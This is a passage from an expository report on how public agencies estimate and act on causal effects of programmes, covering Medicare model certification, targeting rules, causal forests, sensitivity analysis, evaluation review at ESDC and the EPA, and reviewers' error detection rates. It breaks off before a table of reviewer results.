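If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected saving must be at least 1.28 times its standard error for the likelihood of any saving to reach 90%, and 1.64 times for it to reach 95%. An expected saving of $100 million with a standard error of $60 million would pass. With a standard error of $100 million, the likelihood would be only 84%, and the model would fail, even though expanding it would save money on average. The threshold therefore protects Medicare from expensive mistakes but also rejects some models that would have saved money.

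By January 2025 the centre had tested 70 models and CMS had certified four, all of which saved money during testing. CMS has never expanded a model mainly because it improved quality, although that is one of the two legal grounds for expansion. GAO explains that the early models aimed chiefly to cut spending, and that evaluators usually measured quality from billing claims, which contain little about patients' experience. The evaluators' choice of outcomes therefore made it hard to justify expansion on quality.

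Most models are voluntary, so their estimates are a poor guide to what would happen if CMS made every provider take part. Providers tend to join if they expect to gain and may leave if they face losses. Across 18 completed models, the share of participating provider organisations that dropped out ranged from 0 to 78%.

### One model from estimate to certification

The Home Health Value-Based Purchasing Model, which tied home health agencies' payments to the quality of their care, largely avoided that problem. According to Arbor Research Collaborative for Health's *HHVBP Evaluation Final Report*, CMS ran the model from January 2016 to December 2021 in nine randomly selected states, where agencies had to participate. Evaluators compared changes in those states with changes in the other 41.

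Healthcare Innovation's *Home Health Value-Based Purchasing Model Shows Modest Improvements* (2020) reports on the evaluation available that October. Some measures of quality had improved modestly and Medicare spending had fallen overall, but there was no consistent evidence that the effects grew when CMS applied payment adjustments in 2018. These results supported expanding the model as it stood, but gave little reason to redesign it with larger adjustments.

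The chief actuary certified the Home Health Value-Based Purchasing (HHVBP) Model on 13 October 2020 (Spitalnic, 2020). CMS announced on 8 January 2021 that the model had met the legal criteria, but acknowledged that higher spending on emergency visits had offset part of the savings on hospital and nursing-facility stays (CMS, 2021). CMS's *Expanded Home Health Value-Based Purchasing Model* reports that agencies' quality scores improved by an average of 4.6% and that Medicare saved an average of $141 million a year. The national version began in 2022 and covered about 12,000 agencies by January 2025.

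Data that arrived after the certification also showed savings. CMS's *Home Health Value-Based Purchasing Model* estimates the savings over all six years at $1.38 billion, or 1.9% relative to the other 41 states. That averages $230 million a year. But the last two years fell during the pandemic, which may have affected the two sets of states differently.

The Center for Medicare Advocacy objected that the model discriminates against people with long-term conditions that aren't improving, and limits their access to care. CMS's six-year evaluation found no change in the overall use of home health services and no adverse effects on access. The finding on overall use can't settle the dispute, because use could fall in one group without changing the total. For example, if all patients had used the services equally, a 10% fall among a fifth of them and a 2.5% rise among the rest would leave the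 total unchanged. Answering the objection requires an estimate of the model's effect on patients with chronic conditions.

Value judgements can also enter the savings estimate itself. Another certified model, the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program, coached people at risk of diabetes and saved $2,650 per person in its first 15 months. People who avoid diabetes may live longer, and Medicare then pays for their care for longer. Conway (2016), in *Actuarial Certification of Prevention Models*, told the chief actuary that CMS had decided to exclude the cost of longer lives from net spending.

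Suppose coaching added an average of three months of life and Medicare spent $1,000 a month on each person. The extra $3,000 would exceed the early saving, and the programme could fail the test because it kept people alive. Few people would want that result, but the actuary could not have worked out from any data which costs to count, because that depended on what CMS decided the estimate was for.

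### A French programme extended before its results were in

France Travail, the French public employment service, launched a trial in vocational schools. The trial had a strong design because a lottery chose the schools, but the government extended the programme nationally in 2025 without waiting for the full results. Alliancy reports that Pierre Cahuc, the economist working on the evaluation, regretted that his team had been unable to give policymakers precise feedback.

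Extending a programme early isn't always a mistake, because waiting also has a cost. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 70% chance that a programme brings net benefits of 10 million euros a year and a 30% chance that it loses 10 million. Results will arrive in two years and settle the matter. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the options have these expected values:

| Option | Expected net benefit |
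|---|---|
| Extend now and never reconsider | 40 million |
| Wait two years, then extend only if it works | 56 million |
| Extend now, and end it after two years if it doesn't work | 64 million |

Extending early is the best option here if the ministry will end a programme that fails, and the worst if it won't. National programmes acquire staff and supporters, so they may be much harder to end than a pilot.

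An early extension also removes the comparison group. Researchers can still compare pupils who left the two sets of schools before 2025, but once every school has the programme, they can't use the original lottery to estimate how later pupils would have fared without it. A government that has to extend before the results are in could preserve some of that evidence by choosing at random which schools join first.

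### Rules for choosing who gets a programme

Individualised effects let an agency go beyond deciding whether a programme should exist and decide who should get it. The simplest rule is to treat a person if the estimated benefit exceeds the cost. Let $\pi(x)$ be 1 if a rule treats people with characteristics $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $\tau(x)$ be the true average effect for those people, and let $c$ be the cost of treating one person. The rule's net value is

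$$V(\pi)=\sum_i \pi(X_i)\,\big(\tau(X_i)-c\big).$$

This is largest if the agency treats everyone for whom $\tau(x)>c$ and nobody else.

Suppose a programme costs 700 dollars per person and 1,000 people are eligible. An evaluation estimates that 400 of them would gain 1,500 dollars each and the other 600 would gain 300 each. Treating everyone yields

$$400\times1{,}500+600\times300-1{,}000\times700=80{,}000.$$

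Treating only the first group yields $400\times(1{,}500-700)=320{,}000$. Targeting quadruples the net benefit because the agency stops spending 700 dollars to produce gains of 300.

Now suppose confounding inflated the first estimate because caseworkers had picked the most motivated people in the first group for the programme. These people would have earned 900 dollars more than the others even without it, so the true gain is 600 dollars, which is less than the cost.

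| Rule | If the first group gains 1,500 | If it really gains 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80,000 | −280,000 |
| Treat the first group only | 320,000 | −40,000 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

The targeted rule still does better than treating everyone, but now it loses money. An error changes the decision only if it puts an estimate on the wrong side of the cost of treatment. If the true gain had been 800 dollars, the estimate would have been off by 700 dollars, but the agency would still have made the right choice. Errors in the other direction also cost money. If the second group really gained 900 dollars each, excluding them would forgo 120,000 dollars.

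As with the forecasts of who finds work, new records wouldn't reveal the confounding if the same caseworkers had chosen people the same way. A randomised trial within the first group would be a much better check.

Random error causes a different problem. Suppose everyone truly gains 600 dollars, so the agency should treat nobody, and each individualised estimate has a standard error of 200. About 31% of the estimates will exceed 700 by chance. The agency would treat roughly 309 of the 1,000 people and lose 100 dollars on each, or about 31,000 in total. Yet the estimates for those 309 people would average about 828, so the agency would expect to gain about 40,000. New data can expose this error, because the same chance errors will not recur.

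Policy learning uses an algorithm to search for a good rule. Rehill and Biddle describe a version that fits a short decision tree to the doubly robust scores, and analysts can also impose a budget. Restricting the search to simple rules, as in the Flemish study, gives up some of the possible gain but makes the algorithm less likely to fit noise. If confounding biases the scores, the rule will be biased too.

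All these rules count a dollar the same whoever receives it. If the second group is much poorer and the ministry counts each dollar they gain as 2.5 dollars, their benefit rises from 300 to 750, which exceeds the cost, so the best rule is to treat everyone. The decision changes because the ministry gives more weight to the poorer group's gains, although the estimates stay the same.

### Models that decide and models that inform

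Rehill and Biddle say a model has direct power if its output determines what happens to people, as when an agency uses an assignment rule to determine who is eligible, and indirect power if it informs a person who makes the decision. They consider indirect power the usual case for causal machine learning in policy, and in 2023 they knew of no government that had given such a model direct power.

In a standard account of policymaking, five steps separate evaluation from the next decision: identifying issues, analysing policy, choosing instruments, consulting and coordinating. At any of these steps, people can bring in other evidence or a solution that the model didn't include. An assignment rule skips most of these steps and can only choose among existing programmes.

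Many fairness techniques for machine learning adjust a model so that its outputs are more equal across groups such as ethnic minorities. Whether this helps depends on how officials use the estimates. Suppose a training course helps a linguistic minority less because nobody teaches it in their language. If officials want to improve the course, making the estimates more equal would hide the problem they need to fix. But if they follow an assignment rule that refuses people with low estimates, the minority loses access to the course, and an adjustment that protects its access could be useful.

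For models with indirect power, Rehill and Biddle propose a different standard, under which a model is fair if it gives decision-makers the information they need to make an accurate value judgement about just outcomes. They warn that causal machine learning could fail this standard if analysts use it on observational records because it is convenient, when they could have run a trial or found a natural comparison. Officials may then trust a biased estimate because they don't understand the method well enough to question it.

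The second concern is that a method for finding differences in a programme's effects may encourage officials to restrict programmes that should be open to everyone. Rehill and Biddle point to studies that used causal forests to exclude households from energy-saving messages when the effects were small but possibly positive. Universal programmes can have benefits that the model leaves out, such as lower administrative costs, broader public support and less stigma.

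A low effect also doesn't mean that someone deserves less help. Rehill and Biddle discuss a trial in Niger in which very poor people did better with cash transfers sent through their phones than with physical cash. People in remote areas without mobile coverage would probably benefit less from phone payments. An assignment rule based only on effects could exclude them because of another disadvantage they already had.

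Rehill and Biddle concede that direct and indirect power can be hard to distinguish, because when an official always accepts a model's estimates, the estimates in effect determine the decision. An agency therefore can't tell from its formal procedures alone which kind of fairness it needs. It also has to find out how often officials override the model, and why.

Their standard also lets the decision-maker define a just outcome, so a model that helped a prejudiced minister harm a minority more accurately would be fair. Rehill and Biddle respond that statistical methods shouldn't be used to overrule the people empowered to make value judgements. That is a reasonable limit on what software should do, but it means an agency also needs laws, courts or elections to restrain the minister. They also acknowledge that officials could use a complicated model to hide an unpopular decision or avoid responsibility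 for it.

Analysts also cannot leave every value judgement to the minister, because they have to choose an outcome first. CMS had to decide whether to count longer lives as a cost before its actuary could calculate net spending. An employment agency that estimates only effects on earnings gives no weight to health or family life. A decision-maker can correct for this only if the analyst explains the choice of outcome.

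Agencies should weigh the concern about restricting programmes against the cost of keeping them universal. In the worked example, treating everyone leaves the agency with 240,000 dollars less to spend on other things. Rehill and Biddle argue that many budget limits result from earlier political choices, which a government could change. But the official running the programme often can't change them. Rehill and Biddle also say that their concerns are partly speculative, since governments had made little use of these methods and nobody had shown that the methods lead officials to restrict programmes.

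### Whether evidence changes what officials do

An accurate estimate has no effect on policy if officials ignore it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors have considerable control over local policy.

The first experiment involved 764 officials, most of them mayors. Each predicted how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the results of a randomised trial of such a programme, knowing only where it had taken place and how many people it had covered. They bid tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and the average bid was worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their predictions towards it on average, though about a quarter didn't change theirs. The researchers found no sign that officials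 favoured results that confirmed their existing beliefs.

Officials gave larger studies more weight, but far less extra weight than the statistics would justify. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, and weighing the two purely by sample size would have given its result 10.9 times the relative weight. By the researchers' calculation, officials gave it only 1.8 times. Preferring larger samples made sense here because all the studies were randomised trials. With observational studies, the same habit could lead an official to trust a precise estimate that is badly confounded.

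In the second experiment, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which trials had shown to be effective. About 38% of those invited attended. The researchers phoned officials 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81% of the municipalities. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the estimate falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

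Hjort and colleagues got similar estimates whether they asked mayors or finance staff, and found no effect on electronic procurement, which the session hadn't covered. Even so, they can't be sure that the research findings caused the change. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. The letters were also cheap and uncontroversial, so a costly programme could be much harder to change.

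*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials run by 30 US cities between 2015 and 2019. The cities tested changes to letters, emails and similar messages with help from the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. The changes raised the rate of the outcomes the cities wanted, such as paying a bill on time, by an average of 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15%.

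Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it had used the tested message after the trial. Cities had adopted it in 20 cases, or 27%.

| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect zero or negative | 25% |
| Positive, but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
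| City already sent a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Message was new | 12% (6 of 52) |

The first three rows suggest that statistical significance made little difference to adoption, but the evidence on effect size is less clear. With about 24 trials in each third, a rough 95% interval for the gap in adoption between the thirds with the smallest and largest effects runs from −4 to 46 percentage points. Forecasters surveyed by the researchers expected a gap of 36 points, which falls within that interval. When cities had tested several versions and adopted one, they chose the most effective version in five out of six cases.

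The forecasters predicted that adoption would be 11 percentage points higher where the city already sent a similar message, but it was 55 points higher. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the 55-point gap mainly to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, but one that sent a new letter just for the trial has to find staff and set up a routine before sending it again. Two new messages had raised outcomes by more than 20 percentage points, and cities still did not adopt them.

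Nobody randomised which messages were new, so this comparison could also be confounded. For example, cities may already have been sending letters about the matters they cared about most. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city and accounted for policy area, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Those checks make inertia a plausible explanation, but they can't rule out unrecorded differences in priorities.

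If the cities had adopted every effective message, and the effects had lasted, the trials would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the actual improvement was about 0.9 points. They also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages. The employees rated a decision by their leaders to prioritize adoption as a key factor, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful.

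## What a human reviewer can check

A reviewer can catch many of the mistakes that make a causal estimate wrong, even though she can't compare the estimate with the truth. Which ones she catches depends on what the agency gives her. From a written report alone, she can check whether the figures agree with one another. To find other flaws she needs the code, the data, or a conversation with the people who ran the programme.

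### Flaws and what reveals them

| Flaw | What reveals it | Example from a training course |
|---|---|---|
| Coding or data error | Rerunning and reading the code | The script counts people missing from the tax file as out of work |
| Poor overlap | The distribution of people's chances of treatment | Caseworkers trained nearly everyone without recent work |
| Control that postdates the treatment | The date of each variable | The analyst adjusts for job interviews held after the course |
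| False subgroup pattern | Data that played no part in finding the pattern | Older women in one region happened to do well that year |
| Unrecorded confounder | Knowledge of how caseworkers chose people | Caseworkers favoured applicants who seemed motivated |

Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the published numbers, but any mistakes in the code will be repeated. To find those mistakes, a reviewer has to read the code or ask a second analyst to write new code from the evaluation plan without seeing the original.

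The reviewer can check overlap by plotting the estimated chance of receiving training for trained and untrained people on the same axis and looking for ranges where one group is nearly absent.

Controlling for something that happened after the treatment can hide a real effect. Suppose an agency offers a course by lottery, and the course works only by getting people more interviews. Half of the trained people get an interview, compared with 30% of the untrained. In both groups, 70% of those who get an interview find work, compared with 20% of those who don't. The course therefore raises the job rate from 35% to 45%. But if the analyst compares only people with the same interview record, the trained and untrained do equally well, and she reports no effect. A reviewer who asks when the agency recorded each variable will find this mistake without doing any statistics.

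A reviewer can use held-out data to detect a subgroup pattern that arose by chance, but not one that arose from confounding, because the same caseworkers chose the people in both parts of the file. If they gave places to unusually motivated older women, the course will seem to help older women in the held-out half as well.

To find an unrecorded confounder, the reviewer has to ask how people ended up in or out of the programme. She might ask caseworkers what they noticed at interviews but never entered into the system, who turned down a place, and what happened when the programme was full. Sometimes the answers also lead to new data, such as interview notes that an analyst can code.

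### Placebo tests

In a placebo test of a training course, an analyst can run her whole method with earnings from the year before the course as the outcome. If trainees seem to gain 500 dollars from a course they haven't yet taken, the comparison is flawed.

In the jobseeker example, suppose the agency, which never recorded recent work, later obtains the employment records. It would find that 20% of the trained people and 80% of the untrained had worked recently. The course would appear to have lowered employment by 60 percentage points before it started. That result would discredit the naive estimate and suggest that it is biased because fewer of the trained people had worked recently.

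Passing a placebo test tells a reviewer much less. Karlsson (2026), in *Safer causal inference*, calls such checks falsification methods, because they can show that an assumption is wrong but can't establish that it is right. A badly confounded estimate can pass for several reasons:

- **The test is imprecise.** A placebo effect of 150 dollars with a standard error of 200 isn't significant, but its 95% interval reaches 542 dollars. A bias of that size could account for most of an estimated gain of 700.
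- **The analyst has already adjusted for the placebo outcome.** If she matched people on last year's earnings, the groups will have similar earnings last year whether or not they differ in other ways.
- **The confounder is recent.** A divorce may push someone both to enrol and to look harder for work, but leave no trace in earlier earnings.
- **The test addresses a different problem.** Some analysts shuffle the treatment labels at random and check that the effect disappears. In the jobseeker data, about 45% of each shuffled group would have found work, so the effect would vanish and the test would pass. The real estimate of −14 points would still be wrong, because shuffling breaks the link between training and recent work that caused the bias.

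Data from more than one source allow stronger tests. An agency with both a trial and ordinary records can compare the effects estimated from each for people with the same characteristics. A clear difference means something is wrong, but as Karlsson explains, the cause could be confounding in the records or a difference in how the two populations respond.

One method compares many places, such as hospitals, without assuming that their effects are the same. Applied to employment offices, it would test whether differences in how caseworkers choose trainees are related to differences in the outcomes of similar people. If they are, an unrecorded factor may be affecting both. The test assumes that the two would otherwise vary independently. An office that trains more people because local jobs are scarce would break that assumption, and the test could then wrongly point to an unrecorded factor.

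### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

If nobody can rule out a hidden confounder, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis. A famous early example concerned smoking. Karlsson recounts that the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested a genetic factor might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated in reply that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a factor that explains the whole gap must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Few experts thought any gene met that condition.

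Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a widely used modern version in 2020, in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*. For a linear regression, the size of the bias from an omitted confounder is

$$|\text{bias}|=\text{se}\times\sqrt{\text{df}}\times\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}}.$$

Here se is the standard error of the estimate, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of people minus the number of variables. $R_D^2$ is the share of the variation in treatment that the confounder explains, after the analyst has accounted for the recorded characteristics. $R_Y^2$ is the same share for the outcome, after she has also accounted for the treatment.

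Suppose a course raises earnings by an estimated 700 dollars, with a standard error of 100 and 10,000 degrees of freedom. A confounder that explains 2% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome gives

$$100\times\sqrt{10{,}000}\times\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.02}{0.98}}\approx202.$$

If the bias is upward, the corrected estimate is 498 dollars. Other strengths give these results:

| Treatment variation explained | Outcome variation explained | Bias | Corrected estimate |
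|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 202 | 498 |
| 4.9% | 4.9% | 502 | 198 (barely significant) |
| 6.8% | 6.8% | about 700 | about 0 |
| 1% | 40% | 636 | 64 |

Cinelli and Hazlett call the 6.8% the robustness value. With $f$ as the estimate divided by its standard error and by $\sqrt{\text{df}}$, which is 0.07 here, it equals

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right)\approx0.068.$$

More data would not change these figures. With a million degrees of freedom, the standard error would fall to about 10, but multiplying it by $\sqrt{\text{df}}$ would still give 10,000.

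The jobseeker example shows that the formula works when the confounder is known. Recent employment explains 36% of the variation in who got training and about 10.6% of the remaining variation in who found a job. Putting those values into the formula gives a bias of 24 percentage points, which equals the gap between the naive estimate of −14 and the true effect of +10.

A reader could misuse the robustness value by checking only how strongly a confounder is related to the outcome. Adjusting for recent employment reverses the sign of the naive estimate because recent employment is so strongly related to training. But it explains less than 13% of the variation in the outcome, and the naive estimate's robustness value is about 13%, so that reader might dismiss it as too weak to matter.

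Software can calculate the 6.8%, but people who know the programme have to judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible. A caseworker is unlikely to have a view on percentages of variation, so the analyst should compare the confounder with a variable in the file. Suppose last year's earnings explain a further 3% of the variation in treatment and 5% of the variation in the outcome, after accounting for the other variables in the model. A hidden confounder of the same strength would shift the estimate by about 393 dollars. The analyst can then ask the caseworker whether anything she considers at interview but doesn't record matters more than last year's earnings.

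A caseworker knows how she chooses people, but she may not know how much motivation affects their later pay. The agency needs to ask employers or researchers who study the local labour market about that. If their answers and the caseworker's differ from the analyst's guess, the analyst can put those figures into the formula instead.

### How ESDC reviews its evaluations

ESDC has an extensive system of internal checks and outside review for its matching studies. The OECD describes it in detail and generally praises it. ESDC's analysts use a statistical procedure to choose variables for the matching model. When the procedure dropped three variables in one round, the analysts put them back and found that the results barely changed. They also compare four matching algorithms and inspect graphs of the chance of participation to find participants without a close match.

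All four algorithms use the same recorded characteristics, so they would all miss the same unrecorded confounder. Their agreement shows that the choice of algorithm made little difference, but it doesn't show whether differences in motivation biased the results.

ESDC also checks whether participants and their matches had similar earnings trends before the programme, and finds that they did. But it includes earlier earnings in the matching, which partly ensures this result. A stricter test would be to leave one earlier year out of the matching and compare the groups' earnings in that year.

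The OECD found a possible problem by combining published figures. ESDC estimates the effect of its job-search help on employment for Canada as a whole and separately for nine provinces. For the national figure to be right, the average effect in Quebec and the three territories would have to be negative, although the estimates for the nine provinces are all positive. Either those four places are unusual or at least one of the models is wrong. The OECD suggests making this comparison routine.

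It also suggests reporting the estimate from matching alone alongside the final estimate, which adds difference-in-differences. A large difference between the two would suggest that participants and non-participants differ in ways the file doesn't record. The final estimate requires those differences to stay constant over time, so reviewers could then ask whether that is likely.

Three academic economists, Guy Lacroix, Michael Lechner and Jeffrey Smith, have reviewed the evaluations for many years, mostly through written comments on reports. They can assess the design and methods, but they have no access to the data or code, so only ESDC's own staff can find a coding error. The OECD notes that this lack of access is common in such reviews. It recommends publishing summaries of the comments and consulting a wider range of disciplines, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does through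 its Methods Advisory Group.

Lechner invented the modified causal forest, so he is unusually well placed to notice if ESDC misuses it. The OECD doesn't say whether he reviewed the forest studies. A department deciding between his method and matching should also consult someone with no stake in either method.

None of the three reviewers chose trainees in a Canadian employment office. But ESDC has a separate team that works with the provinces and collects interviews and other qualitative evidence. That team could ask caseworkers how they choose trainees and give the answers to the analysts before they settle on a model.

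The OECD reports that ESDC worried about unrecorded motivation among former claimants, since a bereavement or a change in a relationship might prompt someone to seek work without appearing in any file. Partly for this reason, ESDC compared former claimants with people who had shown at least some motivation by coming forward for lighter help.

In its training slides, the Evaluation Directorate infers that conditional independence "holds" because the file records many characteristics. Past earnings probably do reflect some of a person's motivation, but the assumption concerns what the file leaves out, and extra measures of schooling don't make up for missing information about how caseworkers chose people.

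The slides describe the course's length, purpose and age group, but not who decides which applicants get a place, so a trainee can't tell which variables the file should contain. None of their ten steps is a sensitivity analysis. A better slide would list the grounds caseworkers use to select people, mark which ones the file records, and report how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

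ESDC runs a sensitivity analysis on the costs and benefits of its programmes, producing 27 versions by varying the discount rate, the social cost of public money, and how long the effects last. But it doesn't vary the yearly effects, so a minister could see 27 results that all contain the same confounding.

### What a causal forest can show about itself

A causal forest may contain 10,000 trees, too many for a reviewer to read, so analysts use tools that summarise the forest. The simplest is variable importance, which counts how often the trees split on each variable and gives more weight to splits near the top. It can help a reviewer spot a control variable that postdates the treatment, which may rank suspiciously high.

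Variable importance is a poor guide to why effects differ. If a dataset contains five measures of poverty, the trees divide their splits among them, and each may look unimportant. In *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation*, Rehill and Biddle (2024) tried to use variable importance to narrow down 1,936 variables, but it seemed to favour those with many possible values, such as amounts of money. These give a tree more places to split and so more chances to fit noise.

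A single small tree is much easier to read, but a tree fitted directly to raw data tends to be inaccurate and unstable. Rehill (2024), in *Distilling interpretable causal trees from causal forests*, proposes a remedy based on distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one:

1. Fit a causal forest and record its estimated effect for each person, $\hat\tau_F(X_i)$.
2. Using half of the data, fit a small tree whose estimates, $\hat\tau_S(X_i)$, are as close as possible to the forest's.
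3. Discard the tree's estimates but keep its groups, and use doubly robust scores from the other half of the data to estimate the effect in each group.

In step 2, the algorithm minimises the average squared gap between the two models:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(\hat\tau_F(X_i)-\hat\tau_S(X_i)\big)^2.$$

The forest has already averaged out some of the noise in the outcomes, so the small tree is fitted to a clearer pattern. Without step 3, errors from the forest's smoothing would appear in the tree as findings.

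Rehill tested distilled trees on simulated data from the 2016 causal inference competition, limiting trees to four levels. On the original data, the best distilled trees were slightly more accurate than other single trees but less accurate than the full forest. When he added noisy and overlapping variables, they were more accurate than even the full forest in most simulations. An agency can't easily tell whether a distilled tree or the full forest is more accurate on its own data, because the usual measure of fit for real data was too noisy to identify the better model.

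*Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) distils a causal forest into both a decision tree and an ordinary random forest, but only the decision tree would help a reviewer who wants to read the model.

### Couscous and cash transfers in Morocco

Rehill and Biddle applied distillation to a randomised trial of Tayssir, a Moroccan programme that gave cash to families with school-age children. Some families had to send their children to school to get the money. Others received a "labelled" payment, which the programme presented as support for education but paid regardless of attendance. The researchers examined children's scores on a maths test marked from 0 to 4.

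Cash of any kind raised scores by an estimated 0.086 points on average (standard error 0.030). Scores were an estimated 0.086 points lower when the cash had conditions attached than when it was only labelled (standard error 0.037). Because the programme randomised by area, a reviewer has little reason to worry about confounding in these averages and can concentrate on whether the differences between groups are real and what they mean.

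The distilled tree for cash against no cash first split families by how much they had spent on couscous in the past month:

| Group | Estimated effect | Standard error | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 21 dirhams on couscous | 0.075 | 0.025 | 2,378 |
| 21 dirhams or more | 0.243 | 0.056 | 585 |
| 21 dirhams or more, and an activity code below 72 for 5:00 to 5:30 pm | 0.444 | 0.110 | 184 |

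How much couscous a family buys probably stands in for something else, such as how poor the family is, so no sensible ministry would base payments on it. Rehill and Biddle think the activity code mainly separates children who were in education at that hour from those who weren't. Overall, they interpret the results as showing that the most disadvantaged children benefited least. That is useful to know, but they had to work out what the variables meant from their own knowledge of Moroccan households.

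Other parts of the results are harder to interpret. In the tree comparing conditions with labelling, one group of 54 children, set apart by a house roof recorded as "other", gained from conditions. That tree reports 15 estimates, so about one could be significant by chance even if conditions made no difference to anyone.

The trees were also unstable: small changes in the data could produce different splits. Rehill and Biddle fitted 1,000 trees to random halves of the data and kept the one that best matched the forest's estimates for the people outside its half. A reviewer could ask how many of the other 999 also split first on couscous. The broad finding about poverty would look solid if most split first on other measures of household spending, but she should doubt it if they split first on unrelated variables. She should also ask whether the standard errors allow for children in the same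 area having similar results, which matters when treatment is randomised by area.

### Is usability a bigger problem than accountability?

*Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) distinguishes two reasons to want a model that people can understand. Usability means that analysts and decision-makers can learn from the model what a policy does and for whom. Accountability means that the people subject to a policy can find out how the government reached its decision and challenge it. Rehill concludes in his thesis, *Essays on public policy evaluation with the causal forest*, that usability is a much greater concern than accountability in policy evaluation.

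The argument holds only if officials usually make the decisions themselves and use causal forests to inform them. The public can hold an official to account, but the official can't use evidence she doesn't understand.

The Moroccan study supports this view. The researchers had a randomised trial, a sophisticated method and a tree short enough to fit on a page, but they still struggled to explain what the splits meant. Simplifying the model can also make it less accurate. In the 2023 paper's case study on Australian education, Rehill and Biddle found that a simple version increased the error unacceptably. Distillation reduces this loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

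The ranking would change if an agency used the model to allocate places. If a decision tree turns a jobseeker away, she needs to know which branch applied to her and whether the agency recorded her details correctly, and some laws give people rights of that kind. Accountability also matters when an official relies on a summary. If a minister closes a course after seeing one chart, the people who lose their places need to see that chart and the reasoning behind it more than they need to see all 10,000 trees in the model.

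Reviewers may also trust an estimate too much because it is easy to understand. Anyone can understand the naive jobseeker estimate of −14 points, but variable importance and distilled trees describe only the variables in the file, so they couldn't reveal that recent work is missing. An agency with limited time would do better to check how caseworkers selected people before trying to make the forest readable.

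The usability claim remains largely untested. Rehill and Biddle support it with reasoning and worked examples, but not with experiments on whether officials make better decisions with a tree than with a table of group effects.

### Expert panels that grade a body of evidence

Agencies can also ask experts to review many studies together. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this when it reviews its limits on air pollution. Its scientists place the evidence on each pollutant and health effect in one of five categories:

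1. Causal relationship
2. Likely to be a causal relationship
3. Suggestive of, but not sufficient to infer, a causal relationship
4. Inadequate to infer whether there is a causal relationship
5. Not likely to be a causal relationship

For the top category, the EPA must be able to rule out chance, confounding and other biases with reasonable confidence. Its scientists look for agreement between studies with different weaknesses. In studies that compare deaths from day to day in one city, weather can be a confounder but smoking is not, because few people change their smoking habits when pollution rises. In studies that compare long-term death rates between cities, smoking and income are bigger problems than daily weather. If both kinds of study find that pollution is harmful, none of these confounders can easily explain both results on its own. Laboratory studies of people and animals add evidence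 on how pollution could cause the harm.

The EPA's 2019 *Integrated Science Assessment for Particulate Matter* graded the relationship of fine particles (2.5 micrometres or less across) with deaths and cardiovascular disease as causal. It graded their relationship with respiratory disease, cancer and nervous system effects as likely to be causal.

The EPA's outside advisers, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, were divided over whether the evidence on deaths justified the top grade in the draft. The committee's chair, the risk analyst Tony Cox, argued that the agency relied too much on judgement and statistical associations, and should test more directly whether reducing pollution changes health. The committee also said that the draft lacked adequate evidence for its grades on cancer and the nervous system, but the EPA kept both grades in the final version.

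In *Science* in 2019, Gretchen Goldman and Francesca Dominici argued that Cox's approach would set aside much of the relevant evidence and abandon an established way of weighing it. Cox was right that a panel can't remove a bias that all the studies share, and that different experts may put the same evidence in different categories. But a rule that accepts only one kind of study prevents the panel from comparing different study designs, which is its best protection against confounding.

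The choice of experts was also disputed. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a larger panel of specialists on particles that would have advised the committee. The committee itself asked the EPA to reappoint that panel or appoint one with similar expertise. In 2022 a National Academies committee judged the EPA's framework sound if the agency asks well-defined questions and applies the framework properly. It also recommended that the agency explain its judgements more openly.

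Even a firm grade doesn't determine policy, because it rates whether a pollutant causes harm, not how much harm it does at each concentration. EPA scientists had graded the relationship between fine particles and deaths as causal before the agency kept its main annual limit for the particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2020. The agency lowered the limit to 9 in 2024, then asked a federal court in November 2025 to strike down the lower limit.

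## Whether reviewers find errors in causal analyses

A reviewer with the code, the data and a caseworker to question could find many of the flaws in an evaluation. To measure how many of these flaws reviewers actually find, researchers need analyses whose flaws they already know. They can plant errors in an analysis or use published studies with known mistakes.

### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of flawed analyses that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound analyses that she flags. When an analysis contains several errors, researchers usually report the share of errors found instead.

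Suppose an agency commissions 100 evaluations, of which 20 are flawed. Its reviewers flag 40% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones, so they send back eight of each. Of the 84 evaluations that pass, 12 are flawed, or 14%. Without a review, 20% would have been flawed. In general, if $p$ is the share of evaluations that are flawed, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

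Here are the results for four invented groups of reviewers, each given the same 100 evaluations:

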